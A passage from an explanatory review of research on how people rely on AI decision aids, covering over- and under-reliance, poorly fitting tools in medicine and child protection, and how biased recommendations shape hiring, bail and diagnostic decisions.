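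Some of the over-reliance in unpaid experiments is probably indifference due to low stakes, because paying people ten cents a question made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately. Most of the over-reliance remained, though, and nobody knows what effect a larger sum or a professional reputation would have.

The harder problem is that the advice was wrong so often: on nearly every film question, on 12 of the last 40 mammograms and for every label in the drug experiments. No hospital would keep a system like that, so the error rates in these studies are a poor guide to how many patients come to harm. They could be too high or too low, because frequent errors give people more opportunities to go wrong but also more reason to become suspicious than a mostly reliable system would.

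The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, tested AI support in routine care. About 106,000 women had their screening mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard two readings. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and their screen-reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which would have increased if radiologists had missed more tumours, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76). The AI prevented more mistakes than it caused. The trial did not count cancers that radiologists overlooked because the AI had missed them, so automation bias may well have occurred.

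### Experts also ignore good advice

People also fail in the opposite way, by gaining little from a model that does well on its own. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave physicians difficult diagnostic cases, with or without access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some physicians may have rejected good suggestions, and others may have asked the wrong questions or read the replies carelessly, but we can't tell from the scores which of these happened.

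The pathologists' estimates crossed the 25% line towards the AI's in only 67 of 560 cases. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the experts seemed reluctant to accept advice, correct or not, that contradicted their first view. In older research on advice from other people, the average person moved only about 30% of the way towards the adviser's opinion.

Whether people already have an opinion may explain why they, including experts, follow bad AI advice in some cases and ignore good advice in others. The analysts in Anthropic's trial mostly had no opinion when the agent offered one, and the people who answered film questions often had only a vague memory. A doctor who has already settled on a diagnosis may instead dismiss a correct objection from the software. But a prior view doesn't reliably prevent people from being swayed, since the analysts abandoned 60% of their own positions when the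 agent objected to them. Telling everyone to trust AI less is also a poor remedy. Such a warning might have helped some of the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, but the physicians with GPT-4 were already using too little of the information it could provide.

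## When the tool does not fit the people who use it

The physicians who gained so little from GPT-4 might not have done better with a more accurate model if the problem was how they used it. Misfit occurs when a tool's design makes wrong assumptions about its users' knowledge, information, goals or working conditions. It can lead to over-reliance, under-reliance or disuse, where people give up on the tool or never get usable advice from it.

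### Knowledge the users don't have

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that underlines sentences in a child's medical notes that may describe signs of autism. It labels each sentence with a diagnostic criterion and suggests a diagnosis by counting the labels. To check the suggestion, a user has to judge whether a remark such as "does not interact much with other children" meets the criterion. That takes experience with autism, which many of the intended users lack.

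Twenty-one clinicians, eleven of whom had completed their medical training, each decided whether to refer four children for an autism evaluation, using the tool for two of the children. The researchers included two children for whom the tool's suggestion was wrong.

| Correct decisions | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training completed | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 | 15 of 22 |
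| Training not completed | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 13 of 20 |
| All | 20 of 32 (62.5%) | 4 of 10 (40.0%) | 28 of 42 (66.7%) |

The difference between 62.5% and 40.0% was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups' patterns was. The trainees followed every wrong suggestion, while the trained clinicians resisted most of them. This is over-reliance by the less experienced, as in the mammography experiment, but the evidence is only four decisions about two children. One child's notes still contained, by mistake, a sentence saying that the child had autism. The tool suggested no autism, and both trainees who saw that suggestion got the case wrong. Without the tool, three of four trainees got it right.

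In the study by Leroy and colleagues, trainees given correct suggestions were right 69% of the time, compared with 65% for trainees without the tool. This small difference is weak evidence for the study's conclusion that such support can help inexperienced clinicians. Users were about as confident when the suggestion was wrong as when it was right, so their confidence gave no warning of a wrong suggestion.

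People who do have relevant training may make the opposite mistake. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Effective praise mentions the student's effort, for example, and isn't just "good job". GPT-4 labelled each item, and the researchers chose items so that 80% of its labels were right.

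| | Tutors | Lay participants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct with AI labels | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Wrong answers when the label was wrong | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Wrong answers when the label was right | 20.6% | 13.4% |

The tutors over-relied on the AI less than the lay participants did, but under-relied on it more. In a set of 20 items, the AI was right on 16 and wrong on 4, so the tutors' scepticism prevented about 0.4 errors and caused about 1.2. It might have helped overall if they had been better judges of praise than the lay participants, but they scored no higher without AI. The AI also didn't cause all the errors on the items it labelled wrongly, since both groups got slightly more than half of those items wrong without seeing any label.

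### When patients have to ask the right question

A member of the public who asks a chatbot about symptoms needs knowledge both to decide which symptoms to mention and to recognise the right answer among several. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much goes wrong at each step. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 people in the UK read invented medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and imagined they were the patient. They named the conditions they suspected and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Most had to consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually an internet search or their own knowledge.

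| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a model. The groups did about equally well at deciding what to do next.

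The drop from the first row to the second came largely from what participants told the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out information needed for the diagnosis, and the participant supplied more later in only 7 of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

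The drop from the second row to the third partly reflects under-reliance, because participants left out correct conditions that were on the screen. Distrust alone doesn't explain these omissions, since participants were only slightly better at picking conditions than someone choosing from the models' suggestions at random. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. People who can't tell good suggestions from bad will over-rely on some and under-rely on others.

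Doctors routinely ask patients questions to draw out the relevant facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic outpatient study in which the referral letter and the doctor's questions about the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. A chatbot that only answers what it is asked leaves the patient to work out which facts matter. Developers may not notice this in their own tests. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and its scores did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

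The models in that trial are now old and newer ones have more medical knowledge, but the way someone describes the problem can still change the advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a 2026 evaluation by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot for health questions. In more than half of the emergencies, the chatbot recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of a visit to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its recommendations were much more likely to change if family or friends had played down the symptoms, mostly towards less urgent care. These results don't show what patients do with the advice.

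Users with some medical knowledge can get much more from a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 medical students, in which those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The students had different cases and a different task from Bean's participants, so comparing the two studies can't show how much the students' training contributed to the difference in results.

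### The Allegheny tool: different facts and different goals

Users sometimes have information that the tool lacks. The child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, records about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect deserve an investigation. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, produced by the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

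*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the tool worked in its first years. One statistical model estimated the probability that the authorities would remove a child from home, and another the probability that someone would report the child again. Both used county records about everyone connected with the case, including earlier contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health services. The tool converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

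The worker had heard the caller's allegation, which the score didn't draw on, and could also look up the county records. The models predicted what would happen to a child over a long period, but the worker had to decide whether an investigation was needed now. Suppose a teacher reports fresh bruises on a child whose family has no record with the county. A low score could be a reasonable prediction from the records and still be a poor reason to ignore the call. A high score may also be accurate but unhelpful if an investigator visited the family last week. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore don't treat an override as a sign of distrust.

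A technical fault created a natural test of how workers handled wrong scores. For some time, the software misread certain records as zero, so the score on the screen was sometimes too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with the decisions in 11,802 cases from before and after the tool was introduced.

Workers used the tool but did not always follow it. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Workers investigated only 66% of the cases that displayed the label, and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake.

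Workers were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. They investigated cases that should have carried the mandatory label at about the same rate however low the displayed score was, even when it was more than 12 points too low. For scores that were too high, they showed no such clear pattern except at the top of the scale. A worker who missed one of these errors would send an investigator to a family that didn't need one.

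The workers could have corrected many of the errors without noticing that anything was wrong with the software. They could read the correct records themselves, and they had made these decisions for years without a score, so they could judge a case from the call and the records. That is a useful safeguard, but De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the tool arrived, who have never worked without it, would do as well. They also define a correct score as the one the model would have produced from the right data, which may itself misjudge the child's risk. Investigators' later decisions offer some independent support for this standard. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

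Anna Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed the county's call workers and supervisors and interviewed them about the tool. The workers said they knew things about families that the score left out, and that it predicted long-term outcomes while they were concerned with a child's immediate safety. They had received little information about how the tool arrived at a score, and some felt pressure from the organisation not to disagree with it too often. Overrides can therefore look the same in the data whether a worker rejected the score because of something the caller said or because of a mistaken guess about how the tool works. Workers could also agree with a score because of pressure from management, whatever its merits.

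Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared four years of the workers' decisions with those the county would have made by following the algorithm alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points under the workers' decisions and would have been 20 under the algorithm alone. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) calls it ironic that workers had to correct the biases of a tool that was supposed to reduce the workers' own biases.

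County officials objected that the comparison was hypothetical, because the tool never made decisions by itself. Studies that compared decisions before and after its introduction had different results. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the share of Black children investigated fell slightly and the share of white children rose slightly, and concluded that the tool had neither significantly reduced nor worsened disparities. Two other evaluations, by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince (2019) and by Katherine Rittenhouse and colleagues (2024), found smaller racial disparities with algorithmic support. Two of Rittenhouse's co-authors had helped to develop the Allegheny tool.

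These findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng's team compared the decisions workers made using the algorithm with those the algorithm would have made alone, while the other studies compared them with the decisions workers made without it. Workers using the algorithm may produce a smaller gap than the algorithm would alone, and one no larger than workers produced without it. The findings don't settle whether the remaining gap is unfair, because the number of investigations doesn't show how many children in each group needed one.

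It can also help when a tool and its users have different information. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in another US county, where teams of about five workers discuss each report. For randomly chosen families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

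The teams did not achieve this by following the score, and children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated than before. Discussion notes suggest that the score led workers to spend less effort searching a family's history and more considering how the new allegation fitted it. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have alone. These teams investigated low-scoring Black children less often, without a detectable increase in harm, but only 4% of the children in the trial were Black. The score seems to have helped by changing what people talked about, so measures of reliance would have made the tool look nearly useless.

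### Thai clinics where the tool could not read the photographs

An accurate tool may also fail because of the room where it is used. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google (2020) studied an eye-screening system in 11 clinics in Thailand. The system checks photographs that nurses take of patients' eyes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Previously, nurses sent the photographs to a specialist and could wait up to ten weeks for a reply. The system was supposed to give a result within minutes.

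The system's designers had set it to reject poor-quality photographs so that it would not miss disease. But most of the clinics had no room that the nurses could darken properly, and the system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images they submitted in the first six months. Some of the rejected photographs looked readable to the nurses. Under the study's rules, a patient without a readable photograph had to see a specialist at another hospital, which for some meant a long journey and a day off work. Slow internet connections caused further delays. In one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and the nurses screened about 100 patients that day instead of the 200 they had expected.

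The result was disuse. The system gave no advice on a fifth of the images, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they expected the hospital trip to be a waste of time. A table of right and wrong advice like the one in the 100-scan example would leave these patients out, because there was no recommendation to accept or reject. Beede and colleagues relied on observation and interviews, so they can describe why the nurses lost patience, but not how many cases of eye disease the clinics missed or caught as a result.

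### Differences within one profession

People with the same job title may also use the same advice in opposite ways. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed four experiments in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer. It reports 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the samples it describes add up to 314 people. In three of the experiments, the researchers simulated the AI.

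The analysis uses two odds ratios. Self-anchoring is the odds that people kept a wrong first answer despite right advice, divided by the odds that they switched to the right one. Automation bias is the odds that they gave up a right first answer for wrong advice, divided by the odds that they kept it. A value above 1 means the harmful response was more common. The doctor in the 100-scan example rejected right advice on 4 scans and accepted it on 18, so the self-anchoring score is (4 ÷ 96) ÷ (18 ÷ 82) = 0.19. The doctor also followed wrong advice on 9 scans and rejected it on 3, so the automation bias score is (9 ÷ 91) ÷ (3 ÷ 97) = 3.2.

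| Experiment | Clinicians | AI accuracy | Self-anchoring | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 80% | 6.94 | 0.02 |
| Heart tracings (ECGs) | 21 | 70% | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 78% | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 80% | 1.90 | 0.21 |

Unlike the invented doctor, the real clinicians seldom gave up a correct answer for incorrect advice, and in the MRI and endoscopy experiments they rejected correct advice more often than they took it. Their final answers matched the AI's 79% of the time overall, but they changed their minds in only 8% of cases, so most of the agreement existed before they saw the advice.

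The average for the ECG experiment obscures a difference between novices and experts. When the advice came without an explanation, novices changed their answer in 25% of cases and experts in 6%. Self-anchoring was 0.51 for novices and 3.80 for experts, so the experts, not the novices, passed up good advice. In the endoscopy experiment, self-anchoring hardly differed between specialists (1.97) and trainees (1.67). Seniority alone is therefore an unreliable guide to who needs encouragement to use a tool and who needs a warning about it.

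Campagner and colleagues suggest making the MRI radiologists more aware of what the technology can do. That advice is doubtful, because the radiologists were right 79% of the time alone and the AI was right 80% of the time. Always deferring to the AI would have improved their accuracy by only about one percentage point. They would benefit more from knowing in which disagreements the AI was likely to be right.

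The comparisons between subgroups need caution. About 12,000 of the decisions come from the endoscopy experiment, so the pooled figures mostly reflect that experiment. Campagner and colleagues compare many groups on many measures and acknowledge that they did not correct for the number of tests. Some of their confidence intervals also look far too narrow. The seven orthopaedists in the X-ray experiment gave only 84 answers, 12 each, yet the reported interval for the residents' rate of agreement with the AI runs from 74% to 75%. An ordinary 95% interval would span almost 20 percentage points even if it used all 84 answers.

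### What involving users in design has changed

Designers can try to prevent a poor fit by asking the intended users what they need before building the tool. There is more evidence that this affects what people say about a tool than that it affects their decisions.

Reported satisfaction is a poor substitute for measured decisions. In the autism study, the questionnaires alone would have given designers little reason to change the tool. Of the 21 participants, 19 agreed that most people would learn to use it very quickly, and 16 found its features well integrated. But participants made 24 of 42 decisions correctly with the tool and 28 of 42 without it, though the difference could be due to chance.

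Consultation in Allegheny County also produced evidence mainly about attitudes. The county commissioned an ethical analysis before it introduced the tool and an independent evaluation afterwards. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) reports that families and child-welfare workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of such tools. Such approval may matter for legitimacy, but it doesn't show whether a worker will overrule a wrong score.

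In Thailand, talking to users changed the procedure. After its researchers studied the clinics and held workshops with nurses and eye specialists, Google reported in 2020 that a specialist would review unreadable photographs alongside the patient's records before anyone referred the patient to a hospital. This addressed the nurses' complaint about needless journeys. The company did not publish a comparison of diagnoses under the old and new procedures.

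Participation can also change the algorithm itself. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with a charity that delivers donated food, whose donors, volunteers, recipients and staff helped build the rule for deciding who gets each donation. Participants thought the process was fairer, and the researchers found that the new rule also distributed the food more fairly. The recommendations measurably improved, but this doesn't show whether the people who receive them can spot a bad one.

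De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments on a limited form of involvement, in which people could adjust the output of a finished algorithm. People were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they had this control, even though they knew their adjustments would reduce accuracy. Involvement could therefore reduce under-reliance simply by making people more comfortable with a tool, and the same comfort might make them less careful when the tool is wrong.

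The trial by Grimon and Mills comes closest to linking design with decisions and their consequences, because the developers built the tool around needs the workers had expressed. But the teams handling the comparison families had no tool, so the trial can't separate the effect of consulting the workers from the effect of having a score. To separate the two, researchers would have to give some teams a version designed with workers and others a version designed without them, and compare how often each group overruled a wrong score.

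## When reliance makes decisions unfair

The reliance measures described so far combine everyone's cases. A court or a hospital can have a good average while most of its mistakes fall on one group of people. This can happen when decision-makers follow bad advice or reject good advice, or when they do either more often for some people than for others.

### Measuring a gap between groups

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable outcome, such as a job interview, a loan or release from jail before trial. Researchers compare two groups by subtracting one rate from the other, or by dividing the lower rate by the higher. US agencies that enforce employment discrimination law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination.

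Two error rates measure mistakes in bail decisions. The false positive rate is the share of people judged too risky to release among those who would have stayed out of trouble and returned to court. The false negative rate is the share judged safe among those who would have broken the terms of release. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) notes that COMPAS, a risk score widely used in US courts, wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants.

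A decision process can be fair by one measure and unfair by the other. Suppose that 30% of one group of defendants and 50% of another would break the terms of release. An official who predicted every case perfectly would release 70% of the first group and 50% of the second. The error rate would be zero for both groups, but their selection rates would differ by 20 percentage points. The official could release equal shares of both groups only by deliberately making some wrong decisions. Which gap matters more is partly a moral question, but it also depends on how reliable the records are, because police may arrest people in one neighbourhood for things they overlook in another.

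### Adopting a biased recommendation

Decisions can become unfair when software favours one group and its user goes along with it. *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 study by Wilson, Sim and colleagues led from the University of Washington, tested this with 528 people recruited online. Participants screened résumés for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. On each screen, they had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for interview. One candidate was plainly unqualified. The other four were about equally qualified, and their names and student societies suggested that two were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

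The researchers scripted the AI's recommendations. They took the moderate level of bias from tests of real language models and made the strong level as extreme as possible. The results for high-status jobs were as follows.

| Advice | Share of recommendations favouring White candidates | Chance that a participant picked more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
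| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Strong bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Strong bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

The 90% figure implies that each qualified White candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and each of the other qualified candidates about 55%, a ratio of 0.58. Without advice, both groups had about a 75% chance. The 90% figure is not the share of interviews that went to White candidates.

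The study's design made the advice easy to follow. The candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by accepting a recommendation, and even a slight inclination to defer could decide their choice. Each person also saw only two biased screens, which gave them little chance to recognise a pattern. A recruiter who had worked with the tool for months might notice more. But a low opinion of the advice did not reliably protect participants from its influence. Among those who called the recommendations poor, a strong bias against White candidates still lowered the chance of favouring them for high-status jobs by 45 percentage points.

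Some participants took an implicit association test, a sorting task often used in bias training, before they screened the résumés. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first could raise selection of candidates who didn't fit a job's stereotype by 13%. This result is tentative because none of the direct comparisons behind it was statistically significant.

Professionals who knew their software was biased didn't cancel out the bias either. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much borrowed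 money to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

A third of the professionals had no AI, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to each characteristic. This group followed its AI about as often as the group with the fair AI did.

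Neither group followed the AI very closely. Even when its output clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion and no automation bias. But even this weak reliance changed which gender had the advantage. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over otherwise similar men. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men.

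The payment rule may have encouraged this. The generic models were more accurate than the fair ones on the data used to build them (91–92% versus 85%), and most professionals would have earned more by always following either kind. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Someone who thinks this way might recognise a discriminatory recommendation and still accept it.

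### A bias that outlasts the tool

An employer who discovers that a tool is biased can switch it off, but the people who used it may have learned its bias. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants sorted invented tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI was right about most samples and always wrong about those with a 40/60 split. The error was easy to see, and people who worked without the AI rarely made it.

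| Experiment and group | Errors on the 40/60 samples, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 2: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 3: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| 3: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the AI kept making its mistake when they later worked without it. They also made the same mistake on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. Practising alone first did not protect people, since the last group in the table did well until they started using the AI. In experiment 3, 81% of participants said they had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

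These experiments used coloured squares, and the phase without AI came right after the phase with it, so they can't show how long the effect lasts or whether people pick up prejudice in the same way. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot studied social judgements more directly in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They found that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI become more biased themselves. In one test, participants saw images from a popular image generator that over-represented white men as financial managers. Afterwards, they were more likely to pick a white man as the person who probably held that job.

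### Following advice unevenly

A tool that treats two groups identically can still contribute to unequal outcomes if its users overrule it more often for one of them. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 defendants in each of two groups and recommends releasing 600 in each. Officials follow every recommendation to detain but overrule some of the recommendations to release.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
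| Recommended for release | 600 | 600 |
| Overruled by officials | 60 (10%) | 120 (20%) |
| Released | 540 | 480 |

The selection rates are 54% and 48%. An audit of the software alone would find no difference between the groups. The overall rate of reliance would not reveal one either, because officials followed 1,820 of the 2,000 recommendations (91%).

Whether the officials made more mistakes about group B depends on whom they detained. Suppose that 540 of the 600 people recommended for release in each group would have kept to the terms of their release. If officials choose which recommendations to overrule no better than chance, they wrongly detain 54 people in group A and 108 in group B. If they have excellent private information, all 60 of their overrides in group A could be correct, but at least 60 of the 120 overrides in group B would still be wrong, because only 60 people in that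 group would have broken the terms.

Green and Chen looked for this kind of unevenness in a 2019 experiment. They asked 554 crowd workers to estimate the risk that real defendants, whose later behaviour was on record, would miss court or be rearrested. A control group made these estimates without seeing a risk score. Seeing the score lowered the false positive rate from 17.7% to 14.8%, though the score alone would have had a rate of 10.1%. The rate fell by about the same proportion for both races, but people who saw the score still had a false positive rate of 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants.

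When the score was higher than the control group's estimate, participants moved 68% of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54% of the way for white defendants. When the score was lower, they moved about 60% of the way for both. They also set their estimate above the score for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants.

Much of this may have come from participants counting the same facts twice. Their estimates went above the score for defendants with more arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which the score already included, and Black defendants in the data had more of these on average. Race didn't predict departures from the score once Green and Chen accounted for other details of the case. The effect was also modest. Scores that were higher than participants' own estimates raised those estimates by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants,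 a difference that was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

### What happened in courts

Judges in Kentucky have shown a similar pattern. *Who decides* (McKay, 2025) explains that the state's tool sorts defendants into low, moderate and high risk. A 2011 law added a recommendation to set bail without money for people at low or moderate risk. The economist Alex Albright found that this recommendation made judges set lenient bail more often, by 50% according to slides presenting the study. The predictions hadn't changed, so judges weren't simply learning more about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a lenient recommendation has some protection from blame if the defendant goes on to commit a crime. The radiologists who feared a jury had a similar reason to agree with an alarm.

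Albright also found that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. An earlier Kentucky study, which Green and Chen summarise, found no effect on racial disparities overall. Both findings can be true because Albright compared people with equal scores, while the overall gap also reflects differences in scores and how judges treated each group before the law changed.

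In the earlier study, the tool recommended immediate release without money bail for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose only to 35% and then fell back. An American Constitution Society brief (2018) describes a similar lack of effect on incarceration in Kentucky and Virginia, and very large differences between judges in how closely they followed the recommendations. Two defendants with the same score could therefore face quite different odds of incarceration depending on the judge.

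Uneven overrides can be fair. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the risk score that Virginia introduced for sentencing and found that judges systematically went easier on young defendants than the score implied. Young people reoffend more often, but courts have long regarded them as less to blame for what they do. The judges were applying a principle that the score left out. But according to Walter (2023), Stevenson and Doleac also found that following the score's recommendations would have lowered incarceration considerably without harming public safety. In Allegheny County, the call workers' overrides seem to have left racial disparities smaller than they would have been under the algorithm alone.

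A score can also widen a gap when people apply it to everyone in the same way. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, examined separately whether a score changes how risky people think a defendant is and whether it changes how much that risk matters to them. Some of their 2,140 lay participants estimated risk and others decided whether to detain, in each case with or without a score.

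The score made participants respond more sharply to risk. The chance of detention fell by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% and rose by 8.7 points for one with a perceived risk of 60%. Participants saw Black defendants as riskier on average, so the sharper response favoured white defendants. In simulations that isolated this change, detention fell by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants. The gap between them grew from 5.6 to 7.5 points, even though Black defendants were also better off with the score.

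Green and Chen report that the gap in the decisions participants actually made grew from 8.8 to 10.4 points. The average detention rates they give for each race imply a smaller increase, from 9.0 to 9.6. Participants didn't seem to know their priorities had shifted. Those who saw the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who didn't.

Researchers can rarely test directly how risk scores affect judges' decisions, because nobody learns what a detained person would have done if released, and cases with a score may differ from cases without one. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) sets out a method for evaluating risk scores experimentally when a person makes the final decision. Kosuke Imai and colleagues applied it to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge saw a risk assessment only in randomly selected cases.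 In the preliminary data, the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on racial differences in them. It may have widened an existing gender gap by making the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues returned to the trial in a 2025 paper and found that the algorithm's recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. The algorithm alone generally did worse than the judge, whether or not the judge saw its recommendations. Results from one county may not hold elsewhere, but the trial is a useful check on the laboratory results. A judge who mostly ignores a score will pass on little of its bias but will also benefit little from it.

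### When the tool or its user errs more on one group

Software often works less well for people who are rare in its training data. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ueda, Kakinuma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of heart-risk models built mainly on data from men, which assess women less accurately. More data doesn't help if the model predicts the wrong thing. One commercial program used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients compared with equally ill white patients. A doctor who follows such a tool equally closely for everyone will make more mistakes about the group it serves badly.

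Users may also be less accurate for one group of people than for another, and good advice doesn't necessarily fix that. Matthew Groh and colleagues (2024) showed images of 46 skin diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors, who could name up to three possible conditions for each image. The dermatologists included the correct condition 38% of the time and the primary-care doctors 19%. Both kinds of doctor were 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin.

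The doctors then saw suggestions from an AI designed to perform equally well across skin tones. The suggestions raised the accuracy of both dermatologists and primary-care doctors by more than 33% in relative terms. The accuracy gap between skin tones stayed about the same for dermatologists but grew by about 5 points for primary-care doctors, who improved on both light and dark skin but more on light.

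The gap may widen because a doctor has to recognise a good suggestion to use it. A doctor who has mostly seen a rash on light skin can check the AI's answer against memory when the patient's skin is light, but has fewer remembered cases to compare it with when the skin is dark. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly. A 2026 dermatology study found a smaller skin-tone gap with AI help, so a wider gap isn't inevitable.

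### Can explanations help people correct unfair advice?

People might reject a model's advice if an explanation shows that the model relied on gender or race. Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl tested this in 2024. Participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer, and some participants also saw highlights on the words that had supposedly led to the recommendation.

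When the AI's explanations highlighted gendered words such as "she", people thought the AI less fair and overrode it more often. This corrected some stereotyped errors, such as classifying a female professor as a teacher. People accepted more stereotyped errors when the highlighted words seemed relevant to the job. Which words were highlighted affected how much people relied on the AI and how fair the outcomes were, but neither kind of highlighting made people better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

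A model can discriminate without using gender or race directly if it uses a proxy, such as a postcode or the name of a university, that is more common in one group. Navita Goyal and colleagues (2024) found that explanations helped people detect direct bias but not bias through a proxy. With both kinds of bias, explanations tended to make people agree more with the model's biased predictions. When the bias was through a proxy, telling people about the bias, or about the link between the proxy and the group, made their decisions fairer.

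Even people who recognise a bias may not correct for it. Walter describes a 2022 experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which a simple explanation helped more people identify a biased algorithm. But *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, reports that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even when they had an explanation and used the algorithm repeatedly. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see how much weight their AI put on gender, and it still influenced them.

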